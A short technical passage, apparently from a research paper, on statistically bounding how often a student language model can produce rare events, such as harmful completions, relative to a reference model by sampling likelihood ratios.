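Low log loss limits the share c only weakly. The completions in that share have a total probability of at most c/N under P, so they form a rare event, and for large N the best bound on c is about 1 − e^(−ε), which the mixture model reaches. But when the reference is another language model, such as a large model that a smaller one was trained to copy, a developer can estimate c by sampling completions from Q and computing the probability of each under both models. If none of three million samples has a ratio Q/P of 1,000 or more, then with 95% confidence Q(E) ≤ 1,000 × P(E) + 0.000001. This bound covers every event at once,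 and nobody has to judge whether a completion is a poison recipe, but it is useful only if the reference model produces the event no more than about once in a billion completions.
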